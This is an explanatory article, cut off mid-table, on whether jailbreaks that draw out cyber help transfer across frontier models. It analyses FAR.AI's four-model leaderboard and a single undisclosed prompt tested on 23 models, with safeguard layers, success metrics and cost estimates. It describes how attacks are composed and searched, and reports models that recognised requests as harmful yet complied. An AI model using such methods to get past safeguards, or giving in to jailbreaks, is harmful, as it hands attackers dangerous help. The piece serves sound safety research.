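# Whether jailbreaks that elicit dual-use cyber help transfer across frontier AI models

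## What it means for a jailbreak to transfer

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards against misuse and draws out help the developer meant to block. A jailbreak transfers when it also works on a model other than the one its author built it for. Whether this happens among frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, is a practical question in computer security. Defenders routinely ask models for much of the same help that attackers want, such as finding a flaw in a program or showing that someone could exploit it. Security help that is useful to both is called dual-use cyber help.

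Transfer matters because an attacker can try another model when one refuses. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI expects that most attackers would. Some already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who use different models at different points in an operation, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) mentions a threat actor that both OpenAI and Anthropic had caught.

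Researchers differ in how strictly they define transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, call the first model the source and the second the target, and count a jailbreak as transferable if success on the source implies success on the target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a prompt optimized for one model can induce harmful behavior in new ones, even if their architecture or training data differ. A few successes on other models would meet the looser definition but fall well short of the strict one. In practice, testers report transfer as a rate, and many start from public collections of jailbreaks with no particular source model in mind.

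### What stands between a request and an answer

A hosted model runs on its developer's machines, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can intervene in several places. Anthropic lists four safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests, reasoning or answers and can block them. Offline monitoring searches past use for patterns of abuse, and access controls determine who may use which abilities. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

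Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, so the developer has to choose which errors to tolerate. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives it instead and the user is notified. OpenAI took a different approach for one part of Astra, training the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

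All this makes it hard to pin down what "the model" is in a test. The same prompt might work from a new account but not from a flagged one, or stop working between June and July because the developer retrained a classifier. A careless tester could even attribute an answer from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

Most of these layers disappear with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access, and a developer has no control over a copy on someone else's computer. Refusal training remains because it is part of the parameters, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the safeguards were barely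 an obstacle. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre largely attributes faster and cheaper attacks to the spread of hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

The difference in layers affects what a transfer result can show. A jailbreak that works on two open-weight models has only got past the refusal training of each. Angell and colleagues describe the attack that worries defenders, in which an attacker prepares a jailbreak on an open-weight stand-in and then uses it on a hosted model, where it must get past classifiers as well as refusal training. If it fails, the tester often cannot tell which layer stopped it, or whether the two underlying models share the weakness.

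### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Safeguards also need a rule for what to block, and in cybersecurity the words of a request often do not settle the matter. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report how, may ask for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in exactly the words a criminal would use. What separates the two, on Anthropic's account, is who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier that reads text sees little of either. Anthropic trains the classifiers on Fable 5 to tell apart four categories of use:

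| Category | An example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Building ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a penetration test | Block it, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
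| Benign use | Installing security patches | Allow it |

Anthropic treats a search for a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaw, and as high-risk if only Fable 5 can. The category of a request therefore depends partly on what other models can do, and it changes as they improve.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to capability gain, which is what a jailbroken model gives an attacker beyond the tools and models already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that nothing else could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have produced a large gain. Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so a jailbreak with the same result would now score zero.

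Developers deliberately allow their models to help with a good deal of security work, so a model may answer many of the requests in a cyber test without a jailbreak. The share it answers this way is its baseline compliance, and a jailbreak's success rate is hard to interpret without that baseline.

### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that a jailbreak "works on other models too" may mean that the same prompt works on several models, which is transfer in the strict sense. Researchers measure this with a fixed test, which sends the same prepared prompts to every model. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the jailbreak produces an answer that a human or automated judge rates harmful and useful.

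A good deal hangs on how testers collect and judge the answers. Models respond partly at random, and Angell and colleagues point out that even at the setting that should remove the randomness, GPT-4 gave varying responses. They therefore take ten answers to each prompt, and a judge scores each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). From the scores s₁ to s₁₀ they compute two quantities:

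- strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10
- success = the largest of s₁, …, s₁₀

A prompt that gets one answer worth 0.9 and nine worth 0 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Either measure is defensible, but a comparison between models needs to use the same measure and the same number of tries for each model. How the answers are judged matters just as much. Some tests only look for stock refusal phrases, so they would count a rambling non-answer as a success. This is a risk because a jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate or less skilled, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

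A different claim is that several models can each be jailbroken by an attack made for them. The evidence for this claim comes from adaptive tests, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to one model's responses. AISI has found jailbreaks covering a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, but this finding doesn't establish whether the same prompt worked on any two of them. To learn that, a tester would have to take the jailbreak that worked on one system and send it unchanged to the others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes roughly this as a standing process, in which US officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. A model that resists every jailbreak developed on other systems may still be vulnerable to an attacker who spends a week on it alone.

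Finally, several models may be able to produce the same output, perhaps without a jailbreak. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that weaker models could match what a jailbreak had elicited. To support such a claim, a tester gives the other models the same task, notes whether each one needed a jailbreak, and compares the quality of the outputs. The results help assess capability gain but not whether the jailbreak transfers, since the other models may never have been tested with it.

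Other models may also soon be able to produce outputs that only a frontier model can produce now. In mid-2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

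The term "universal jailbreak" can also confuse readers, because it describes the range of requests a jailbreak works on, not the range of models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic uses the term for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors, and CNAS for one that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A jailbreak that is universal on one model may therefore fail on competing models, and even one that unlocks only a single answer could transfer to all of them.

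### Counting on 100 requests

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful cyber requests and a jailbreak built for model A. Under the jailbreak, model A gives harmful and useful answers to 60 of them and model B to 50. It is tempting to report that the jailbreak works on B half the time. But B answers 30 of the 100 when the tester asks plainly. The jailbreak has raised B's rate by 20 points, and that is the most the two rates allow anyone to credit to it. (It may have unlocked more than 20 individual requests, if it also put B off some that B would otherwise have answered. Only a record kept request by request would show this.)

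Whether A and B share a weakness is a separate calculation. If success on A had no connection with success on B, the tester should expect both to give way on

100 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 requests.

Suppose the tester counts 45 requests that succeed on both models. Chance alone would seldom move that count more than about five from 30, so the same requests tend to succeed on both models. The success rates alone could not show this, because rates of 60% and 50% are compatible with any overlap from 10 to 50 requests.

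An overlap of 45 still does not prove that the jailbreak exploits the same flaw in both models, because both may answer some requests without it. If A and B answer the same 30 requests when asked plainly, and continue to answer them under the jailbreak, those 30 count toward the overlap whatever the jailbreak does. Among the other 70, the jailbreak succeeds on 30 for A and 20 for B, so independence predicts 30 × 20 / 70, or about 8.6 in common, and the tester has counted 15. A shared pattern remains, but excluding the requests that both models answer anyway has cut the surplus from 15 to about 6.

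*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) makes this sort of comparison on 150 small models. For each of 25 mixtures of training data, the researchers took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. These runs differed only in their random seed. Two copies of each model then received the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. Every finished model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each model did not refuse each prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly across the prompts.

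Two copies from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 in which prompts broke them, compared with 0.811 for two runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. The data mixture made little difference to which prompts broke a model, but it accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they broke (49%, with a wide interval of 12% to 70%). Two models can thus have similar jailbreak success rates but be vulnerable to different prompts, or be vulnerable to similar prompts but have different success rates.

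The high correlation of 0.779 between models with neither a run nor a data mixture in common is partly due to easy requests and strong templates, the ready-made wrappers that turn a plain request into a jailbreak. Chang and colleagues note that all their models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to break under the strongest templates, so any two would agree to some extent. Using 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates, they estimated how hard each request was and how strong each template was, and subtracted both effects. The gap in correlation between copies of one run and separate runs on the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation between separate runs after the subtraction was at most about 0.48.

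A prompt's general strength carried over best. The top 10% of prompts for one model broke a model trained on different data about 92% as often as they broke the first. The ranking at the top was far less stable. The best template for one model was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. These figures come from billion-parameter models with no external classifiers, and the judge recorded whether a model refused, not whether its answer was useful. The 150 models also had the same safety training, unlike frontier models from competing developers, so 0.779 is a poor guide to how much those frontier models would overlap.

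## The same 1,500 attacks on four leading models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a test of four leading commercial models with their developers' safeguards in place: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

In this fixed test, Grok and Gemini were each vulnerable to hundreds of attacks. No attack worked often enough on Fable or Sol to meet FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak.

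### How the test worked

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them to work with any request. An attack combines several techniques. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team took two samples. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a specialist who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand, favoring techniques that had worked well before. Both samples were spread about evenly over the same 23 core approaches, which kept the red-teamer from relying on a single favorite.

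None of these attacks targeted a particular model, so any evidence of transfer has to come from comparing which attacks worked where.

The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose. In cyber, these technical requests cover six topics, including malware, network intrusion and privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have). Outside specialists reviewed the technical half, and FAR.AI revised requests that someone could plausibly pass off as legitimate. FAR.AI therefore tried to exclude requests much like a penetration tester's request for an exploit, which is the hard case for safeguards. The cyber results mostly concern plainly malicious help and are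 weaker evidence about dual-use cyber help.

Running every attack with every request on four models would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4, or 2.16 million, answers. FAR.AI saved most of that expense by testing in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The attack goes out with 8 of the domain's requests and must succeed on at least 4.
2. It goes out with 24 different requests and must succeed on at least 12.
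3. It goes out with all 72 requests. If it succeeds on at least 54 (75%), it counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The early stages should discard few good attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests.

### Deciding what counts as success

A model can sound cooperative without providing harmful help. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave says developers now often train models to answer the safe part of a dangerous question instead of refusing it. A judge that checked only for a cooperative opening would count such an answer as a successful jailbreak.

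FAR.AI therefore used three automated evaluators, all running on the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini. Each gives an answer a score from 0 to 1, and the answer must pass all three:

| Evaluator | What it rates | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the answer helps with the harmful request | 0.75 |
| Relevance | Whether it addresses what the attacker asked | 0.75 |
| Rubric | The share of expected harmful details it contains | 0.5 |

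The expected details came from answers a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave to the same requests, so an answer can pass all three evaluators while containing only material an attacker could already get elsewhere. Passing is evidence that the safeguards failed, but it does not show that the answer made the attacker more capable.

To check the evaluators, FAR.AI staff labeled 600 answers by hand. The evaluators agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of them. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the successful ones (58 of 246). They did better on cyber, where they wrongly flagged none of the 92 failed jailbreaks and missed 11.4% of the successful ones (5 of 44).

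Because of these misses, FAR.AI has probably undercounted the jailbreaks that meet its own definition of universal. If the evaluators overlook 11.4% of cyber successes, and the misses fall evenly across requests, an attack has to work on about 61 of the 72 requests for the evaluators to count 54, the 75% threshold. The miss rate is based on only 44 successes, so it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 24%. That range would put the real threshold anywhere from 57 to 71 requests.

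These error rates are less reliable because staff rechecked only the answers on which human and machine disagreed. After the first round of labeling, they reviewed those 84 answers without seeing either verdict. They did not recheck the other 516, so any mistake made by both human and machine would have gone uncorrected. The procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, and the rate rose from 86.0% to 89.0%.

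The other problem is that we don't know how often the evaluators would overlook a successful jailbreak on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the ones that resisted the attacks. FAR.AI drew 200 of the 600 answers from earlier models by these developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of the 200 was a successful jailbreak in the final labels, so a miss rate can't be calculated. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%) are close, which makes a comparison between Google's and SpaceXAI's models more reliable.

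### Results by model, and for cyber alone

The first two columns of results below count attacks that were universal in at least one of the five domains. The other three columns cover only cyber.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cyber requests answered with no jailbreak | Plain cyber requests blocked before the model answers | Estimated cost of finding a universal cyber jailbreak |
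|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 3 of 72 | 0% | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 0 of 72 | 0% | $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 of 72 | 87.5% | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 72 | 100% | over $14,200 |

Expert attacks were universal far more often than random ones. The rates were 77% and 6.3% on Grok, and 46% and 1.8% on Gemini.

In cyber, random search was enough to find universal jailbreaks for both Grok and Gemini. Baseline compliance explains little of this result, because FAR.AI chose requests that models would refuse. It sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any of the ten answers passed. Even under this lenient rule, Grok answered only 3 of the 72 requests, so if an attack succeeds on 54, at least 51 of those successes are due to the jailbreak.

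When FAR.AI asked each model to classify the requests, the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, labeled all 72 cyber requests harmful. They still helped under the right attack, so mistaking the requests for innocent ones doesn't explain their compliance.

The blocking column suggests one reason for the split. Anthropic's system stopped every plain cyber request before the model began to answer, and OpenAI's stopped seven in eight, while Google's and SpaceXAI's stopped none. The pattern was similar in biology, where all four companies blocked most plain requests and random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. Google and SpaceXAI evidently had ways to block requests but did not apply them to these cyber requests.

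On Cognitive Revolution, Gleave gives some reasons a company might do this. Developers started with biology, the focus of their voluntary commitments, and a safeguard takes roughly a year to refine before release. A wide safety margin also works for biology but not for code, because malware that hides deep in an operating system resembles ordinary driver software, and coding tools bring in much of the revenue.

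Blocking by the first filter can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's system blocked under 3% of plain chemical requests, yet Sol still yielded no universal jailbreak in that domain. Its refusal training or some later check must have stopped the attacks. The blocking rates also cover only plain requests, and a jailbreak may disguise a request well enough to get past the first filter.

### What the dollar figures can and cannot show

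FAR.AI summarizes its results as the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak. It assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries attacks one by one, screening each on eight requests and running a full test of about 100 only if it passes. The estimate depends on the price per query, how many attacks work, and how different the working attacks are from each other. The formula gives less weight to similar attacks because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

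The dollar amounts depend a lot on the assumptions. Breaking Grok on cyber costs $206 under the cost model above, but $954 if the attacker skips the screening and gives every attack the full test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the figure at $24. For Gemini, skipping the screening raises the cost from $581 to $6,200, so Gemini is about three times as expensive to break as Grok with the screening and more than six times as expensive without it.

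The order of the models is steadier. Under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, Grok remained the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, with Sol and Fable far above both. An attacker without the toolkit would face different costs, so the figures should be read as a comparison between models and not as market prices. Sol and Fable have the same figure, "over $14,200", in all five domains, so it does not rank those two. It is a lower limit based on finding no jailbreaks, and how much it rules out depends on the sample size.

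### What zero successes in 1,000 rules out

Suppose a fraction *p* of all random combinations would be universal on Fable. The chance that 1,000 independent draws contain none of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003.

Finding no successes is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. This calculation uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut in which the upper limit on the rate after *n* trials without a success is about 3/*n*.

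The result does separate the strong models from the weak ones. If Fable or Sol were as vulnerable to random attacks as Gemini, at 1.8%, the chance of 1,000 attacks in a row failing against it would be less than one in ten million.

But 0.3% of more than 100 million combinations is over 300,000 attacks, so FAR.AI's toolkit could contain that many universal jailbreaks even though the sample contained none. At that rate, an attacker choosing combinations at random would need about 333 attempts on average to find one. FAR.AI bases its lower limit on cost on the same 0.3% bound.

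One person deliberately chose the 500 expert attacks, so they should not be treated as a random sample, which would give an upper limit of 0.6%. Their failure is good evidence that this red-teamer's preferred combinations do not work on Fable or Sol, but much weaker evidence about the attacks another expert would try.

Neither limit covers attacks outside the toolkit. Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break Anthropic's or OpenAI's models within weeks. The limits also apply only to attacks that FAR.AI's procedure would have recognized, so there could be any number of attacks that work on half of all cyber requests. Gleave concedes that the field may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that elicits a single crucial answer can do serious harm.

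### How much transferred

Universal jailbreaks did not transfer from the weaker pair to the stronger pair. None of the 448 attacks that were universal on Grok or the 249 that were universal on Gemini was universal on Fable or Sol. The test gives little reason to expect that a jailbreak that works reliably on Grok will work as reliably on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model.

Anthropic's system may have blocked many of the jailbroken requests before Fable answered, as it did all the cyber requests sent without a jailbreak, so these results don't establish that the underlying models have different weaknesses.

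Some attacks must have transferred between Grok and Gemini. Both models faced the same 500 expert attacks, of which 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, which is 116 more than the number of attacks, so at least 116, or half of Gemini's total, must have been universal on both. The overlap could be as high as 231, and the expected number would be about 178 if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other. The totals are therefore not enough to tell whether an attack that succeeded on one model was more likely to succeed on the other.

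The guarantee is also weaker for cyber than it first appears, because these totals count any attack that is universal in at least one domain. A counted attack might be universal for explosives on Grok and for chemical weapons on Gemini.

Each attack also combines several techniques. One technique may get past Grok's safeguards and a different one past Gemini's, and the attack will count as universal on both even if the models share no weakness. This helps the attacker, who doesn't need to know why the combination works, but it makes it harder for a researcher to tell a common flaw from two separate ones.

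#### A correlation that is easy to misread

Timm and colleagues ranked ten model-domain pairs (Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains) by how often random attacks succeeded, and again by how often expert attacks succeeded. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 means the orders are identical, so a typical pair moved by about one place. The correlation compares random attacks with expert attacks, though it might look like evidence of transfer between models.

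The expert did best where random attacks already did well, so the expert had improved attacks on existing weak points rather than finding new ones. The comparison is between two ways of composing attacks, so a correlation of 0.93 would be possible even if no single attack worked on both models. Both search methods used the same 67 techniques, which makes agreement more likely, and the ten points come from only two models. Biology probably raises the correlation, because both models were strong there, which places two points near the bottom of each ranking.

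If the finding holds more widely, a developer could still use a cheap random test to identify which domains need attention before an expert starts work. The test would be less helpful for predicting whether an attack found on Grok will work on another company's model.

#### Techniques that help on both models

Following single techniques gives better evidence. In the random sample, a program decided randomly and independently whether to include each technique in an attack. The difference in success rate between attacks with a technique and attacks without it is therefore a fair estimate of what the technique adds.

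Some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini across the domains, while others helped only in some combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues give three examples of each pattern. These six examples, chosen from 67 techniques, show that both patterns exist but not which is more common. Grok and Gemini were also the two weakest of the four models, so a technique that works on both may not help on a third.

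The red-teamer chose the techniques in the expert sample from earlier experience and did not tune the attacks to any of the tested models. The selection still worked much better than chance on both Grok and Gemini, which suggests that knowledge of what works carries over to new models, at least where safeguards are weak.

#### Mechanisms and exact prompts

The researchers believe that the mechanism behind a jailbreak transfers when it is adapted to a new prompt. They expect the exact wording of a public jailbreak to work less well, because developers patch widely circulated versions, so they rewrote the techniques they had collected.

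FAR.AI's reasoning is plausible, but it was an assumption that the test did not check. To check it, FAR.AI would have had to send the original public prompts as well as the rewritten ones and compare the success rates. Without that comparison, it's impossible to say how much the rewriting contributed, and the originals might have worked just as well on Grok.

FAR.AI itself had published a counterexample two months earlier. According to its *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks. The two positions are compatible if an exact prompt's usefulness depends on whether the developer has patched it. An old prompt may then work for years on a neglected model but fail within days on one whose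 developer is attentive. The DeepSeek case also involves two models from one company, so it isn't evidence that exact prompts transfer between companies.

Gleave says that attacks researchers optimize using the internals of an open-weight model also transfer less well to commercial models than they used to, and attributes this to increasingly different training methods. This is an expert's impression from an interview, without figures, but it is consistent with the view that the details of an attack transfer less well than its underlying idea.

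Defenses do not automatically spread between companies either. FAR.AI used its collection of techniques to write a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily found version of these attacks should reliably draw harmful help from a model. A model that passes is not necessarily secure, but one that fails, in FAR.AI's view, lacks protections that competitors already have in production, such as filters on requests and answers or monitoring of the model's reasoning. Gleave says that one developer will treat a universal jailbreak as a top-priority emergency while another will reply that fixing that kind of problem is not on its roadmap. If so, some of the weakness that Grok and Gemini share may exist because neither company had put such protections in place, rather than because training produced the same flaw in both models.

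### What the test left out

The attacks were ordinary chat messages, some with scripted follow-ups. The models had no tools and did not work through long tasks on their own, unlike the AI agents now used in much real security work. FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks, which can be far more effective against strong safeguards but cost more to run. It held back some of the other attacks it knew.

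These omissions matter for cyber because a fixed chat test does not cover adaptive attacks or coding tools. In September 2026, FAR.AI reported on its *News* page that an adaptive attack on Qoder, a command-line coding tool, had succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. Qoder was not among the four models, so the result does not change their ranking.

No one checked whether the harmful answers were correct, either. The evaluators looked for specific, relevant detail, so a confident answer could pass even if its code had a fatal error. The researchers argue that the jailbreak tax has largely disappeared in the most capable models, and that it could not explain such a large difference between the four models anyway. The second argument is stronger here, because worse answers from Grok would not make Fable easier to jailbreak.

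Small differences in test conditions are less worrying. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of June 29 and the other three models in the week of July 13. It first ran Fable and Sol at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok and Gemini ran at high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have put Fable and Sol at a disadvantage, but they still resisted the attacks.

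The four-model comparison includes no open-weight models. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, but that the team is still working out a fair standard for them. An attacker whom Fable refuses would therefore have easier options than the comparison suggests.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but its *News* page had announced no further edition as of September 22, 2026. Other organizations have since published comparisons that include newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests the safeguards of 54 models against chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are per attempt, whereas FAR.AI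 counted attacks that work on three quarters of a domain, so we cannot use them to measure how far Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. It also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. FAR.AI's ranking does not, so a model that refused everything would come top even though it would be useless to a defender.

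## One fixed prompt tried on 23 models

FAR.AI's totals show how many attacks worked on Grok and how many on Gemini, but not how many worked on both. Testing a single prompt on many models avoids this problem, because every success on a model other than the one it was built for is a case of transfer. In 2026, a researcher who had found a jailbreak while working at MATS, an AI safety research program, published the results of trying one undisclosed prompt on 23 models from seven providers without adjusting it for any of them. The prompt succeeded on nearly every request with some models and on none with others.

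The providers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The test included no OpenAI models.

### The prompt and the requests

The researcher made the prompt in September 2025 by modifying a research tool built for another purpose. The researcher needed two or three hours to get the prompt working reliably on one model, and roughly three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four frontier models tried at the time, then finalized the text after a few more days of refinement. Some of the 23 models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, came out more than half a year later, so nobody could have tuned the prompt to them.

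This prompt was chosen for testing on 23 models because it had already worked on three out of four. Its success rates therefore probably overstate how well a typical jailbreak transfers.

The requests came from *ClearHarm*, a public test set by Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories of request that a model should always refuse. They kept five (biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code) and had the model write examples. The set has 179 requests, 29 of them about cyber.

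The study deliberately excluded dual-use requests, because an attack can appear to succeed on one just by rewording it into a legitimate request that the model is allowed to answer. Excluding them makes successes easier to interpret, but it means that the cyber results, like FAR.AI's, are weaker evidence about dual-use help.

The researcher sent each of the 179 requests on its own and then inside the jailbreak prompt. Nineteen models were tested twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set to high. Two more were tested only in the first condition and two only in the second, so each condition had 21 models and the test produced 42 × 179 = 7,518 answers to jailbroken requests.

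Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers with StrongREJECT, a published scheme that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing their harmful help is. Only a score of 1 counted as a success. This is stricter than FAR.AI's threshold, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

### Where it always worked and where it never did

The clearest results lie at the extremes:

| Model | Success with reasoning off | Success with reasoning high |
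|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | about 100% | about 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 100% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | about 20% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

With reasoning off, the prompt got at least one fully harmful answer from 17 of the 21 models, and with reasoning on, from 15 of 21. So the same prompt can work on models that different companies trained separately. But Meta and Anthropic each have some models that gave a fully harmful answer and some that didn't, so the developer alone doesn't predict the result.

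Claude 3.7 Sonnet had helped write the list of 179 requests that a model should always refuse, yet it answered all of them when given the prompt. The model could evidently identify such requests as harmful and still comply.

The same model can be much more or less vulnerable depending on whether reasoning is turned on. Turning it on cut the prompt's success rate on Kimi K2.5 by 76 percentage points, with no change to the model's parameters. Kimi K3 explicitly called the prompt a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning records. But reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash less safe, apparently because they accepted the prompt immediately and used the extra reasoning to produce more harmful detail.

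A newer model may score zero because its developer patched this prompt, and it may still be vulnerable to a close variant. The researcher began reporting the prompt to developers in September 2025, wherever there was a way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to make such reports, but that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

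The failure of one known prompt is poor evidence that a model is secure, and this matters most for SpaceXAI's models. In the autumn of 2025, Grok 4 was among the models that the prompt jailbroke most reliably. In later tests the Grok models were much more resistant, and Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer about cyber, which was partly complete. The researcher suspects a patch but has no confirmation of one. Yet Timm and colleagues found Grok 4.5 the easiest of their four models to jailbreak, with hundreds of other attacks.

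A similar worry applies to the requests. ClearHarm has been public since June 2025, so developers of later models could have used its 179 requests in safety training.

### The cyber results

Across all the runs, the prompt succeeded on 47% of cyber requests and 37% of the rest. The gap was much larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests with reasoning off and 19 with it on. Its combined rate of 78% was about 57 points above its rate in the other categories.

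The ten-point gap comes only from models that answer some requests and refuse others, since a model that answers everything or nothing has no gap between categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 2 of the 42 runs, and its 57-point gap contributes about 2.7 of the ten points (57 × 2 / 42). Both categories' averages also depend on which models are included, and would rise with another DeepSeek model or fall with another recent Claude.

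The Gemini, Grok and Kimi models answered some of the 179 requests without any jailbreak, so their success rates overstate the prompt's effect. This probably matters little for Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyber, since it answered none of FAR.AI's 72 plain cyber requests, although those were different requests. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 when asked plainly, mostly describing the material as public knowledge, but none when the same requests were placed inside the jailbreak prompt.

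Reasoning seems to have protected Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat, but a difference of seven cyber requests in one run could be partly chance. The judge also gave a zero to some answers in which the safeguards had failed. In about ten of the 179 answers with reasoning on, and two with it off, Gemini started to comply and then collapsed into repetition or unrelated text.

Zero successes on 29 cyber requests is weaker evidence than zero on 179. By the rule of three, the true cyber success rate on one of the resistant models could still be as high as about 10%.

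### Which layer stopped the prompt

To find out which layer stopped the prompt, the researcher counted how often each provider's interface returned an empty answer. An empty answer suggests something outside the model blocked the request or the reply, while a written refusal suggests the request reached the model.

| Model | Empty answers | Successes | What probably stopped the prompt |
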